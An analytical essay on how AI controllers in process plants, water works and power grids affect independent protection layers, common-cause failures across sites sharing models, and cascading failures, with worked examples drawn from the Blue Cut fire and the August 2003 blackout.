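The protection layers must be independent of the AI in practice as well as on paper. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and it must be capable of stopping the accident. Staff must also maintain it, prove its claimed reliability and audit it periodically.

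Plants were failing some of these tests before AI arrived. Chambers and colleagues found that some fuel companies handled links between upsets and layers inconsistently, and that some split an upset into steps and assumed without good reason that the steps were independent. Most of the studies used some unsuitable or very uncertain data, and most did not check how much the result depended on them. At one site, operators watched the tank gauges and could stop a transfer themselves. The backup was a separate high-level alarm, but the staff who heard it had to contact the ship and colleagues on site to stop the flow. An analyst who counted these as two independent layers would have missed that they relied on some of the same people. The sample was small, covered only fuel storage and is now 17 years old, but such links are no easier to see when they run through software.

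AI can also weaken a protective layer it isn't connected to, by advising less frequent testing. A safety valve that has seized shut looks the same as a working one until someone tests it. For a single valve, the probability of failure on demand is roughly half the rate of hidden faults multiplied by the time between tests. A valve that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and is tested annually therefore has a probability of about 0.01. If an AI maintenance tool advises testing every two years, that doubles to 0.02. The same advice for both the safety system and the relief valve would make accidents four times as frequent. Companies already use AI to plan maintenance, so analysts need to check whether its advice covers safety equipment.

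Companies must also resist loosening the limits around an AI. According to TR 5469, simple limits on a machine-learning controller can be so tight that it does little more than follow them, which removes the reason for buying it. The company then has a financial reason to widen the limits. The incentive can be subtler when the AI works well, because a controller that keeps the liquid level or pressure very steady lets managers run the process closer to its maximum, where it is often more profitable. A smaller upset can then become dangerous, and the operator has less time to respond.

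To count an operator as a layer of protection, Purdue University requires about 20 minutes between the alarm and the danger, a control room that always has staff, and written procedures and training. If a company used up half of those 20 minutes, the operator would no longer count, and the calculated accident rate would rise tenfold. According to Process Improvement Institute, some companies never count people as a layer because human error is so hard to measure.

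AI can help operators as well as hinder them. If an alarm normally gives 15 minutes' warning, an assistant that predicts it 5 to 10 minutes earlier, as Honeywell's reportedly did at Ruwais, could give the operator enough time for their response to count as a safeguard. But CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, that staff who rely on AI can miss what it misses, and that when AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Operators may also lose the skill to run the process by hand.

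Keeping AI out of the safety function has to include keeping it out of the function's development. TR 5469 has separate categories for AI that works inside a safety system and AI used only to develop one. A coding assistant that drafts shutdown logic belongs to the second category, and its mistakes could stay in the safety system for years. The software part of the new IEC edition adds requirements for such development tools, but coding assistants are already on sale.

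The argument also assumes that AI causes the same kinds of upset as before, only more or less often. LOPA covers only the upsets on the analyst's list. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that fail when a part breaks. A system with AI can cause harm while every component behaves as its designers intended. They demonstrated their alternative method on a chat-monitoring system, not a plant, but the concern applies to process control. An AI could choose a temperature, flow and pressure that are each within limits but unsafe together. The alarms and the safety system might not respond, because engineers set them to watch each value separately.

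An AI that reduces the total number of upsets can still raise the accident rate if it makes unusual upsets more common. In an invented example, a column has 0.1 ordinary upsets a year, which all three layers of protection can stop, and one unusual upset in 1,000 years, which only the relief valve can stop. The unusual upset accounts for about 90 percent of the accident risk. If an AI halves the ordinary upsets but doubles the unusual ones, total upsets fall by almost half and the accident rate nearly doubles. The plant's logs would show only the drop in upsets. No published data show how often AI produces unusual upsets, but the example explains why TR 5469 has a category for AI that is outside the safety function but changes how often the safety system must act, instead of treating such AI as irrelevant to safety.

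The number of plants that meet all these conditions is unknown. Yokkaichi appears to meet most of them, and Fadhili kept its existing safety functions, but the companies chose to publicise these projects, which are probably more careful than average. Few organisations in the Takepoint survey had formally reviewed what their AI could do to the process or its safety systems. A plant that hasn't done such a review may still have independent layers, but its managers don't have the evidence to say so.

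### Accidents and shutdowns

Meeting every condition shows only that a plant's own accident rate is low. In the course's diagram of the column accident, every branch in which a protection layer works ends in "No event". LOPA would likewise count no accident if the safety system cut the heat, even though the column would stop producing. With the example's figures, the safety system cuts the heat about once in 100 years. If an AI failure also disables the alarm layer, that rises to about once in ten years, and most of the extra cost is lost production.

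Shutting down a single plant is acceptable if it prevents an explosion. But LOPA is done one plant at a time and doesn't cover whether two plants stop on the same day. A faulty AI update could disrupt many power stations or water works within an hour, and the protection layers at each one could work exactly as designed. The region would lose its electricity or water even though every plant still met its limit of one accident in a million years.

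## How could AI make many facilities fail at once?

If two water works run the same AI dosing model, one defect in it can stop both on the same day, even if they are on different rivers and share no pipes, staff or power supply. An engineer would normally treat failures at two such sites as independent. AI can link distant sites through shared models, training data, updates or computers. It can also cause properly working controllers at many sites to react to one signal at the same moment.

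### Shared models, data, updates and cloud services

A supplier that has trained a good chemical dosing model has an incentive to sell it to hundreds of water works, because each extra copy costs almost nothing. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, explain that software fails when an operating condition triggers a hidden defect. Identical copies can therefore run for years without trouble and then fail together when the trigger reaches all of them. In a learned model, the defect may come from a gap in the training data. For example, a model trained on data with no severe drought may misjudge the dose when rivers run low and warm. A drought usually affects many water works in the same summer, so many copies could make this error at once.

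Sites can have the same blind spot even if they buy from different suppliers. Two suppliers might train their models on the same public records, or on the same simulator of a treatment plant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, treats vendor names as weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models and use the same tests. Developers fix the errors that tests reveal, so an error that the shared tests miss can survive in every product.

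Updates can cause many sites to fail at the same time. A defect in an old model may cause trouble at different sites years apart, as each encounters the conditions that trigger it. But a faulty update can reach every site within hours and take effect at once, as in July 2024, when an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. A supplier can reduce this risk by updating a few sites first, but it has to wait long enough for a defect to appear before updating the rest.

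A cloud outage can disrupt many facilities at once even when the AI model works correctly. If twenty water works send their measurements to one data centre and receive set points in return, an outage leaves all twenty without new set points. The harm depends on how each site responds. A local controller that holds the last safe set point may keep the water flowing for hours, but a plant has much less time if its staff have forgotten how to choose set points by hand. All twenty sites would also need the supplier's help at the same time.

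In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count all of these as parts of an AI supply chain, along with software libraries and hardware. An attacker who compromised a shared supplier could use it to reach otherwise independent organisations. Thapa and colleagues also point out that models of physical dependence don't show such links. A regional planner's map might show which pumping stations rely on which substation, but not which stations run the same software. The survey sorts published work by type of risk and doesn't estimate how often each type occurs.

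### Twenty sites

Suppose each of twenty sites has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. On average, 0.2 sites fail each year. If the sites are independent, the probability that exactly five fail in the same year is

15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000013

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five sites out of twenty. Adding the cases with six or more failures brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

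Now suppose that a tenth of each site's failures come from a cause that strikes all twenty sites (a common-cause fraction β of 10 percent). Each site still fails with probability 0.01, and the average is still 0.2 failures a year. But the shared event has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the chance that five or more sites fail in the same year is about 1 in 1,000, some 730 times higher than with independent failures. The practical difference is larger still, because independent failures would mostly fall on different days, while a shared cause could stop all the sites together.

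If AI halves each site's failure rate and β stays at 10 percent, the shared event still has probability 0.0005. The table compares this with other combinations.

| Case | Chance that a given site fails in a year (p) | Shared fraction (β) | Average failures a year | Chance of five or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0000014 |
| Conventional control, little sharing | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
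| Conventional control, more sharing | 0.01 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| AI halves failures | 0.005 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| AI halves failures, much more sharing | 0.005 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

Simultaneous failures become rarer only if β times p is lower with AI than it was before:

β(with AI) × p(with AI) < β(before) × p(before)

To make simultaneous failures rarer, AI has to cut the failure rate by a larger factor than it raises β, the fraction of failures that are shared. An AI that halves failures breaks even if it doubles β. If β rises from 2 to 10 percent, the AI has to prevent more than four failures in five. The rule leaves out independent failures that happen to coincide, but in this example those matter only if β is below about 0.014 percent, or one shared failure in every 7,300.

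Conventional control also has shared suppliers, so comparing AI with the first row of the table would be unfair. The oil and gas equipment that Hauge and colleagues studied had high shared fractions without any AI. Those figures apply within one installation, and the fraction between separate sites is probably lower, but it isn't zero.

The value of β for AI is harder to estimate because, as Shorthill and colleagues note, there is little operating data on shared software failures. They instead have experts rate a system's defences on a scorecard adapted from the Humphreys checklist. They raised the upper limit for β to 99.9 percent because they expect redundant components that run identical programs to fail together in a large share of cases. The lower limit is 0.1 percent, for software with thorough defences. This range is so wide that the break-even rule could favour either side.

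The method also handles sites that share different things with different neighbours, by giving each link its own β. For example, all twenty works could rely on one cloud service, with a β of 2 percent, while eight of them also run one vendor's model, with a β of 10 percent. The chance of losing all twenty in a year is then 0.0002, and the chance of losing those eight is 0.001. If the eight works split into two groups of four with different vendors, one vendor's failure could stop at most four works instead of eight, but either of two vendors could now cause such a failure.

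An operator who looks only at one site sees none of this. The AI halves that site's failures whatever the value of β, so buying it makes sense for each of the twenty owners, but the region bears the extra risk.

### The Blue Cut fire

Automated controllers have already failed at the same time without any AI. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage power lines in southern California, and at 11:45 two wires of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should, and the fault itself disconnected no solar plants. Yet the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar generation, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards.

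The cause was in the inverters, the devices that convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. An inverter continually measures the grid's voltage and frequency, and it stops if either leaves set limits. NERC traced the loss to three groups of inverters:

- About 700 megawatts disconnected because the short circuit distorted the voltage wave for an instant, and the inverters' software calculated a frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. The settings required a disconnection within 10 milliseconds, too little time for the software to correct its mistake, followed by a wait of about five minutes.
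- About 450 megawatts paused because the voltage had dropped below 90 percent of normal. These inverters did what their settings told them to do, and returned to full output over about two minutes.
- About 100 megawatts disconnected after starting such a pause, for a reason the manufacturers had not yet found.

The 700-megawatt loss was a common-cause failure, because many inverters made the same measurement error. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault into their equipment, one inverter model gave a frequency very close to the 57-hertz limit. The 450-megawatt loss was a synchronised response by working equipment.

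The plants disconnected together partly because of how manufacturers read a NERC standard. Its table listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less, and many manufacturers took this to mean that a plant must disconnect at that point. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a plant may do so if it needs to protect its equipment. Many manufacturers had also taken their default settings from a different standard, meant for generators under 10 megawatts on local networks, because the electrical code required a certificate that relied on it. Inverters from competing companies could therefore share the same weakness.

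The grid absorbed the loss, and its frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Once the local utility and grid operator knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to low voltage, about six times the amount lost in August 2016.

The frequency error was easy to fix. The manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The pauses were harder to fix. One manufacturer estimated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Simultaneous losses still occur. On 25 March 2024, a fault in the western grid led to the loss of 1,046 megawatts from 28 solar and wind units. WECC, which oversees that grid's reliability, describes three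 more events from the following three months in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. The causes may have differed from those of 2016, but in each case protective equipment correctly cleared an ordinary fault and many generators were lost anyway.

### Many controllers, one signal

Smart thermostats show how devices can come to act in sync during normal use. Lee and Zhang at Cornell University studied data that Ecobee thermostat owners had volunteered to share. The devices let homes cool at night and reheat them automatically before people get up. Utility Dive reported that the average daily morning peak in heating demand was 40 percent higher than earlier estimates, which had left out this reheating. The thermostats were working normally, but many followed much the same schedule.

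Zhang told Utility Dive that the effect wasn't yet a problem for the grid, because few homes in the region had heat pumps, but that it would become one as electric heating spread. He said that heat pumps starting at exactly the same moment can overload a small local network, and that a random delay, which Cornell's graduate housing uses, solves this. A delay of a few minutes does little to reduce the wider morning peak, because most people still want a warm home at about the same time, so he recommended much better insulation.

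More capable controllers can make the problem worse. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) simulated homes that each plan their heating to minimise their own electricity bill. All the homes receive the same prices, so they all heat in the same cheap periods, and total demand swings sharply. The prices were based on how much electricity people would use before reacting to them, so a cheap hour is no longer a good time to heat once thousands of homes move their heating to it. Coordinating the homes instead cut the morning peak by 26 percent and the evening peak by 28 percent, compared with thermostats that held a fixed temperature.

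A fixed-temperature thermostat can't cause this kind of surge because it doesn't respond to prices. An AI optimiser is useful because it does, and the better it responds, the more closely its behaviour will match that of other good optimisers. Optimisers running industrial pumps, compressors and electric furnaces could cause similar surges, and a single industrial site can draw as much power as thousands of homes.

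Engineers can break up synchronised loads without central control. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, designed an algorithm that lets air conditioners and heat pumps drift out of step without communicating. They proved that it works for identical units and showed in simulations that it also damps swings in the combined load of units that differ. This makes synchronisation one of the easier causes of simultaneous failure to block, but someone has to monitor the total load because each site measures only its own.

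### Do learned systems make the same mistakes?

Buying from several suppliers gives a region less protection when their separately built AI systems tend to make the same errors. Research on this began with algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking made by an algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

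If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it would have had an independent opinion of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to buy, although both would hire better people on average if neither bought it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate.

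Waterworks don't compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the twenty sites face a similar conflict, because each owner gains from the AI while the region's risk can rise. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is surprising because it doesn't depend on an unexpected change in conditions. They also mention the more familiar worry that a shared algorithm can fail everywhere when conditions do change unexpectedly, which is more important for infrastructure.

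Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that critics have overstated the harm of monoculture. They argue that, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modelled. These are good arguments about hiring, but they don't carry over to infrastructure, where the number of failures isn't fixed and one water works failing doesn't keep another running.

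Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can hold more information than one. They suggest combining them into a single ensemble that everyone uses, though they are unsure whether this is practical. In hiring, an ensemble could recover most of the information lost by relying on one algorithm. If the same ensemble ran the control systems at every site, it would probably make fewer errors, but each error would be repeated across all the sites.

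*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

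On the larger set, pairs of models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and so did pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

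Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants independently at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but the simulation illustrates that having 20 separate employers can give applicants little protection against being rejected by all of them.

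Their main measure shows how similar two models' wrong answers are, but the twenty-site calculation depends on how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured that directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model that used the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3 percent. Chen attributes the gap to problems that defeat all the models for a common reason, which comparing pairs cannot reveal. The estimate is based on only 17 shared failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even the low end is above the prediction. An engineer who compared controllers two at a time could therefore underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

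Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

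### How far this carries over to process control

None of these experiments tested a controller on plant data. The results apply most directly where plants use language models themselves, which was rare in October 2024. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found some traditional models but no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology in the reports they reviewed, though many reports didn't make clear which kind of AI was used. Suppliers have since begun to sell control-room agents and coding assistants, which could spread the same mistake widely. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs. Engineers at competing companies might therefore ask different assistants for the same shutdown logic and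 receive programs with the same flaw.

Small models that set valves or targets are less likely than language models to fail together. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while a process model usually learns from one plant's records or a simulator of that plant. A process model also outputs a number, so two controllers can err in opposite directions. If one water works pumps too much and its neighbour too little, the errors partly cancel. When two language models pick different wrong options, their errors don't cancel in this way.

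Some of the reasons language models make correlated errors also apply to process models. One is a common source, such as a simulator, a set of sensor records or a vendor's algorithm. Another is the difficulty of the task. Models from every provider failed on Chen's 17 problems, and a plant upset can be hard for any model because none of the training data included anything like it. Separately built controllers could then fail together even if they shared no code. Suppliers may also start to build controllers on large general-purpose models trained on data from many plants, which would make the comparison with language models much closer.

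Developers could train models that make different mistakes, but they rarely try to. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. It adds that ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. A buyer who wants independent controllers could run candidates from several suppliers on the same recorded upsets and count how often all of them fail.

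### Do differences between plants prevent shared failures?

Plants differ in their pipes, pumps, climate and operators, and suppliers tune each model to its site, as Yokogawa did at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Engineers can argue that these differences make shared failures less likely, and Shorthill and colleagues partly support this. A defect needs a trigger, so differences in inputs or maintenance can mean that only some copies fail. Hauge and colleagues found in practice that, for some kinds of equipment, certain installations had no shared failures while others had an excessive number.

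The twenty-site example shows how much variety is needed. Suppose a trigger reaches all the sites with probability 0.001 a year, but local differences give each site a 50% chance of escaping it. About ten sites would still fail, so the probability of losing five or more stays at about 0.001. If each site has a 90% chance of escaping, typically only two fail, and the probability of losing five or more falls to about 0.00006, which is still about 40 times the figure for independent sites.

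Physical differences also give little protection against a shared command. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) simulates a population of varied heating or cooling units. Normally, each unit switches on and off at its own times, and total demand is nearly constant. The simulation then raised every unit's temperature setting from 20°C to 21°C at once. Each unit had been keeping its temperature between 19.25°C and 20.75°C, and the new lower limit was 20.25°C. Every unit below that limit was now too cold, so all of them would switch in the same direction. Total demand swung widely for several hours before the differences between units spread out their switching times again. In the Blue Cut fire, the shared command was a threshold in a settings table, and it disconnected solar plants at many sites.

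Tuning a supplier's model for each site also gives limited protection against simultaneous failures. The supplier tunes the model on data from the site's normal operation, which rarely includes extreme conditions. Two tuned models may therefore behave differently in normal conditions but similarly in a flood, when both rely on what the supplier's original model learned. They would also still share the supplier's code, update system and cloud service.

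A shared model can also be repaired for every plant that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan note that errors are easier to find when every outcome depends on one algorithm. A supplier with a hundred customers could learn of a defect from the first plant it affects and correct the other ninety-nine, while a hundred plants with their own software might each have to discover their own faults. This would lower both p and β, but only if the trigger reaches the plants one at a time. A drought that builds over weeks may leave time for a correction, but the Blue Cut inverters disconnected within a fraction of a second, too quickly for one.

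## How could AI help a local fault spread?

When one unit stops, it can add to the load on those still running, so a failure can cascade even among units that share no software, supplier or signal. AI could make cascades more likely by using up the spare capacity that absorbs the extra load, or by acting faster than staff can follow. It could also make them rarer by detecting overloads early, when they are often easy to relieve.

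### Three power lines

Suppose three identical power lines bring 300 megawatts into a city, 100 on each line. Each line can carry up to 140 megawatts. Above that limit it overheats, and protective equipment disconnects it. If a tree knocks out one line, the other two must carry 150 megawatts each to meet the city's demand. The protective equipment soon disconnects one of them, which leaves the last line to carry all 300 megawatts. That line is then disconnected too, and the city loses power.

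With 60 percent spare capacity, each line can carry 160 megawatts, and the two remaining lines hold.

| Case | Load on each line (MW) | Limit of each line (MW) | Load on each remaining line after one trips (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent spare | 100 | 140 | 150 | Blackout |
| 60 percent spare | 100 | 160 | 150 | Power stays on |
| 60 percent spare, then an optimiser raises the load by 10 percent | 110 | 160 | 165 | Blackout |

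The threshold is 50 percent because two lines must carry the load of three. With eleven parallel lines it would be 10 percent. In real networks, power divides according to the electrical properties of each path, so one line may take most of the extra load.

*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the N-1 criterion as the standard test of a grid's resilience. To pass, the grid must keep working safely if any single line fails. The network with 60 percent spare capacity passes only until a line trips. Another failure would then black out the city, so operators have to rearrange the network or reduce demand before a second failure occurs.

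The amount of demand operators must cut to stop a cascade rises quickly. In the 40 percent case, an overloaded line may take minutes to heat up. If operators cut 20 megawatts of demand in that time, each remaining line carries 140 megawatts and 93 percent of the demand is still met. If they don't and the second line trips, they would have to cut 160 megawatts almost immediately.

### Optimisation and spare margin

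Owners often buy an optimiser to get more out of equipment they already have, and using spare capacity is an obvious way to do that. In the last row of the table, every line is at 69 percent of its limit and no alarm sounds, but losing any one line would cause a blackout. The network stopped meeting the N-1 criterion when the total load passed 320 megawatts, less than 7 percent above the starting load.

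Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, cite evidence from several models that a grid has a critical loading at which the risk of cascading failure increases sharply. An optimiser could load a grid past that point for a small gain in output, and day-to-day operation would look much the same on either side of it.

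Engineers can prevent this by making the N-1 criterion a fixed constraint on the optimiser. But a grid has several kinds of margin, and an optimiser may neglect any that are missing from its goals. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) tested this on a simulated grid with nine connection points in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*. They trained one set of AI controllers to avoid line overloads, including those that would follow the loss of a line. They trained a second set to also improve damping, which is how quickly the grid's oscillations die out after a disturbance. Poor damping preceded the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

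Both sets caused almost no overloads in 500 new sequences of changing demand. Only the second set learned to use voltage settings, and it ended with much better damping. In the simulations, the better-damped grid could also withstand a short circuit for longer before its generators fell out of step. The first set still had better average damping than a policy that acted only on overloads, so it did no harm. But it left a safety margin unused because its reward did not encourage using it. The grid was tiny, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had to invent the demand patterns because they had no representative real data.

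AI can also make a smaller margin safe by improving forecasts, because part of any margin covers uncertainty. In the network with 160-megawatt lines, an operator whose demand forecast could be 20 megawatts too low should plan for no more than 300 megawatts. A forecast that is never more than 10 megawatts too low would allow 310 with the same protection. The smaller margin is safe only while the forecast stays that accurate, and a heatwave that makes the forecast less accurate can also overheat the lines.

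Engineers can also design an AI controller to protect margin directly. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller, tested on a simulated grid, that prepares for announced line outages by simulating the loss of the line and, if necessary, changing the network in advance. It also preserves the power stations' room to reduce their output, and it makes cost-saving adjustments only if the forecast load on the lines stays within a safe level. The difficulty is commercial, because an owner earns money from extra output every day but may need the margin only once in ten years.

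### Why fewer small blackouts can mean more large ones

AI could erode a grid's safety margin even while it prevents outages. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a transmission grid that engineers upgrade as demand grows. They found that some measures against small blackouts could make large ones more frequent.

This can happen because small and large blackouts both depend on the gap between demand and capacity. Engineers learn from small blackouts which lines to strengthen, and the upgrades widen the gap again. If small blackouts stop, some of those upgrades stop too, while demand keeps growing.

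In the three-line network with 60 percent spare capacity, demand that grows by 2 percent a year passes 320 megawatts in the fourth year. As demand grows, an AI controller might relieve each brief overload by sending power over other routes. Customers would have no outages, so the company would have little reason to build a fourth line. If a storm then brought down a line on a hot day, when the other routes were also full, the whole city could lose power.

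The result assumes that the grid drifts towards its limits and that failures prompt upgrades. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) describes OPA, a well-known model of this type, in which slowly rising demand pushes the grid close to full capacity. According to the paper, there is not enough statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves this way.

Newman and colleagues point out that recorded blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, in which very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. This pattern fits their model, but other models can produce similar patterns. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* also describes a self-organising model that settles into an exponential distribution, in which very large blackouts are far rarer than under a power law.

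Planners also test future grids against the N-1 criterion. A company that builds new lines whenever its calculated margin gets too small doesn't rely on blackouts to decide when to build, so preventing them wouldn't harm its planning. AI could even improve that planning by recording every overload it relieves, which would give engineers far more evidence than a short list of outages. But the company would have to treat those records as a reason to invest, even though no customer had complained.

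### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know that its alarms had failed.

The program that produced the alarms stalled soon after 14:14. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

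At 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a 345-kilovolt line touched an overgrown tree and tripped, although it was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after losing the first line to make the grid secure again. The second line tripped after 26 minutes, before the operators knew about the first.

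These three trips had a common cause, the untrimmed trees, but the failures that followed were a cascade. Power shifted to smaller lines, which sagged and tripped one after another. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, tripped at more than 120 percent of its rated load, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. That was about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the affected area. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for making such cuts, and its operators did not try to make them by hand.

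The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When a neighbouring utility called to confirm that a line between the two utilities had tripped earlier, FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms and so no problem. A nuclear plant called three times about disturbances. The operators began to suspect trouble at about 15:35 but thought it was on someone else's system.

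Better monitoring could have helped a great deal. FirstEnergy's computers were still sending accurate data to neighbouring control centres, so a program running elsewhere with access to that data could have reported the lost lines within seconds. A program running on FirstEnergy's two failed servers would have stopped with them. The regional coordinator, MISO, received signals from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff missed them. They had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, which software could easily have done.

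Some remedies needed no AI. A test alarm every few minutes would have exposed the stalled program, and better tree trimming would have prevented the first three trips. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the failed alarm processor. An AI monitor could have given FirstEnergy's operators most of an hour's warning, but someone would still have had to decide to cut off customers.

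### Protection that mistakes an overload for a fault

The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit when it tripped. Its protective relays were impedance relays, which divide the voltage on a line by the current. During a short circuit the voltage drops and the current surges, so this ratio is low and the relay disconnects the line. A severe overload on a weakened grid can also lower the ratio. Before the line tripped, the voltage at one end was 90.8 percent of normal and the current was 120 percent of the line's rating. The ratio was about 76 percent of its value at normal voltage and rated current (0.908 ÷ 1.2).

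An impedance relay monitors three zones. The first covers most of its own line, and the relay responds to faults there immediately. The second extends a little past the end of the line and has a short delay. The third reaches much further, with a longer delay, and serves as a backup if other equipment fails. Because of its long reach, a smaller fall in the ratio of voltage to current can trigger it.

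Many of the important lines that tripped in the next five minutes had relays whose zone 3, or a zone 2 with similar settings, responded to overloads. Each relay protected its own line, but disconnecting that line pushed more power onto others. The Task Force found that these trips widened and accelerated the cascade. Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire similarly misread a brief distortion as a fall in frequency.

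A learned protection system could repeat this mistake in ways that are harder to predict. Engineers can compare a relay's fixed threshold with the worst overload they expect, but a neural network's threshold depends on its training data. Large cascades are too rare to provide many real examples.

But AI could also tell overloads from faults more reliably, because it can use more information than one ratio. A short circuit changes the voltage and current almost instantly, while the Sammis-Star line had been overloaded for about 24 minutes. If an AI mistook a short circuit for an overload, though, the line would stay connected and could be destroyed. It would be safer to use AI to search simulated emergencies for relays that would trip unnecessarily. Engineers could then correct those relays' settings, and the simple relays would still control when lines disconnect.

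### Speed and tighter coupling

The 2003 failures took an hour to develop in Ohio and then about seven minutes to spread across the region. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, so the slow phase is their only chance to act. Automated control could shorten that phase. If one utility's AI relieves its lines by sending power through a neighbour's grid, and the neighbour's AI does the same, the problem could spread to several companies before anyone reads the first alarm.

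The pace of failures can matter even without operators intervening. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* compares simulations in which all overloaded lines fail at once with simulations in which they fail one by one. Simultaneous failures tend to produce either very small or very large blackouts. When lines fail one by one, the power flows can readjust after each loss, and large blackouts are significantly smaller and less likely. Automation that disconnects several overloaded units at once would bring a grid closer to the simultaneous case.

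AI can also tighten the links between different kinds of infrastructure by running down the reserves that protect one system from failures in another. Suppose a town uses 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and keeps 12,000 in its hilltop tank, enough to last 12 hours without pumping. An optimiser that saves money by waiting for cheap electricity might let the tank fall to 3,000 before refilling it. A power cut at that point would leave the town without water in three hours, which may be before the grid recovers. This is one form of the tighter coupling that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about. A minimum tank level would limit the risk, and an AI with a good storm forecast could fill the tank before the power fails.

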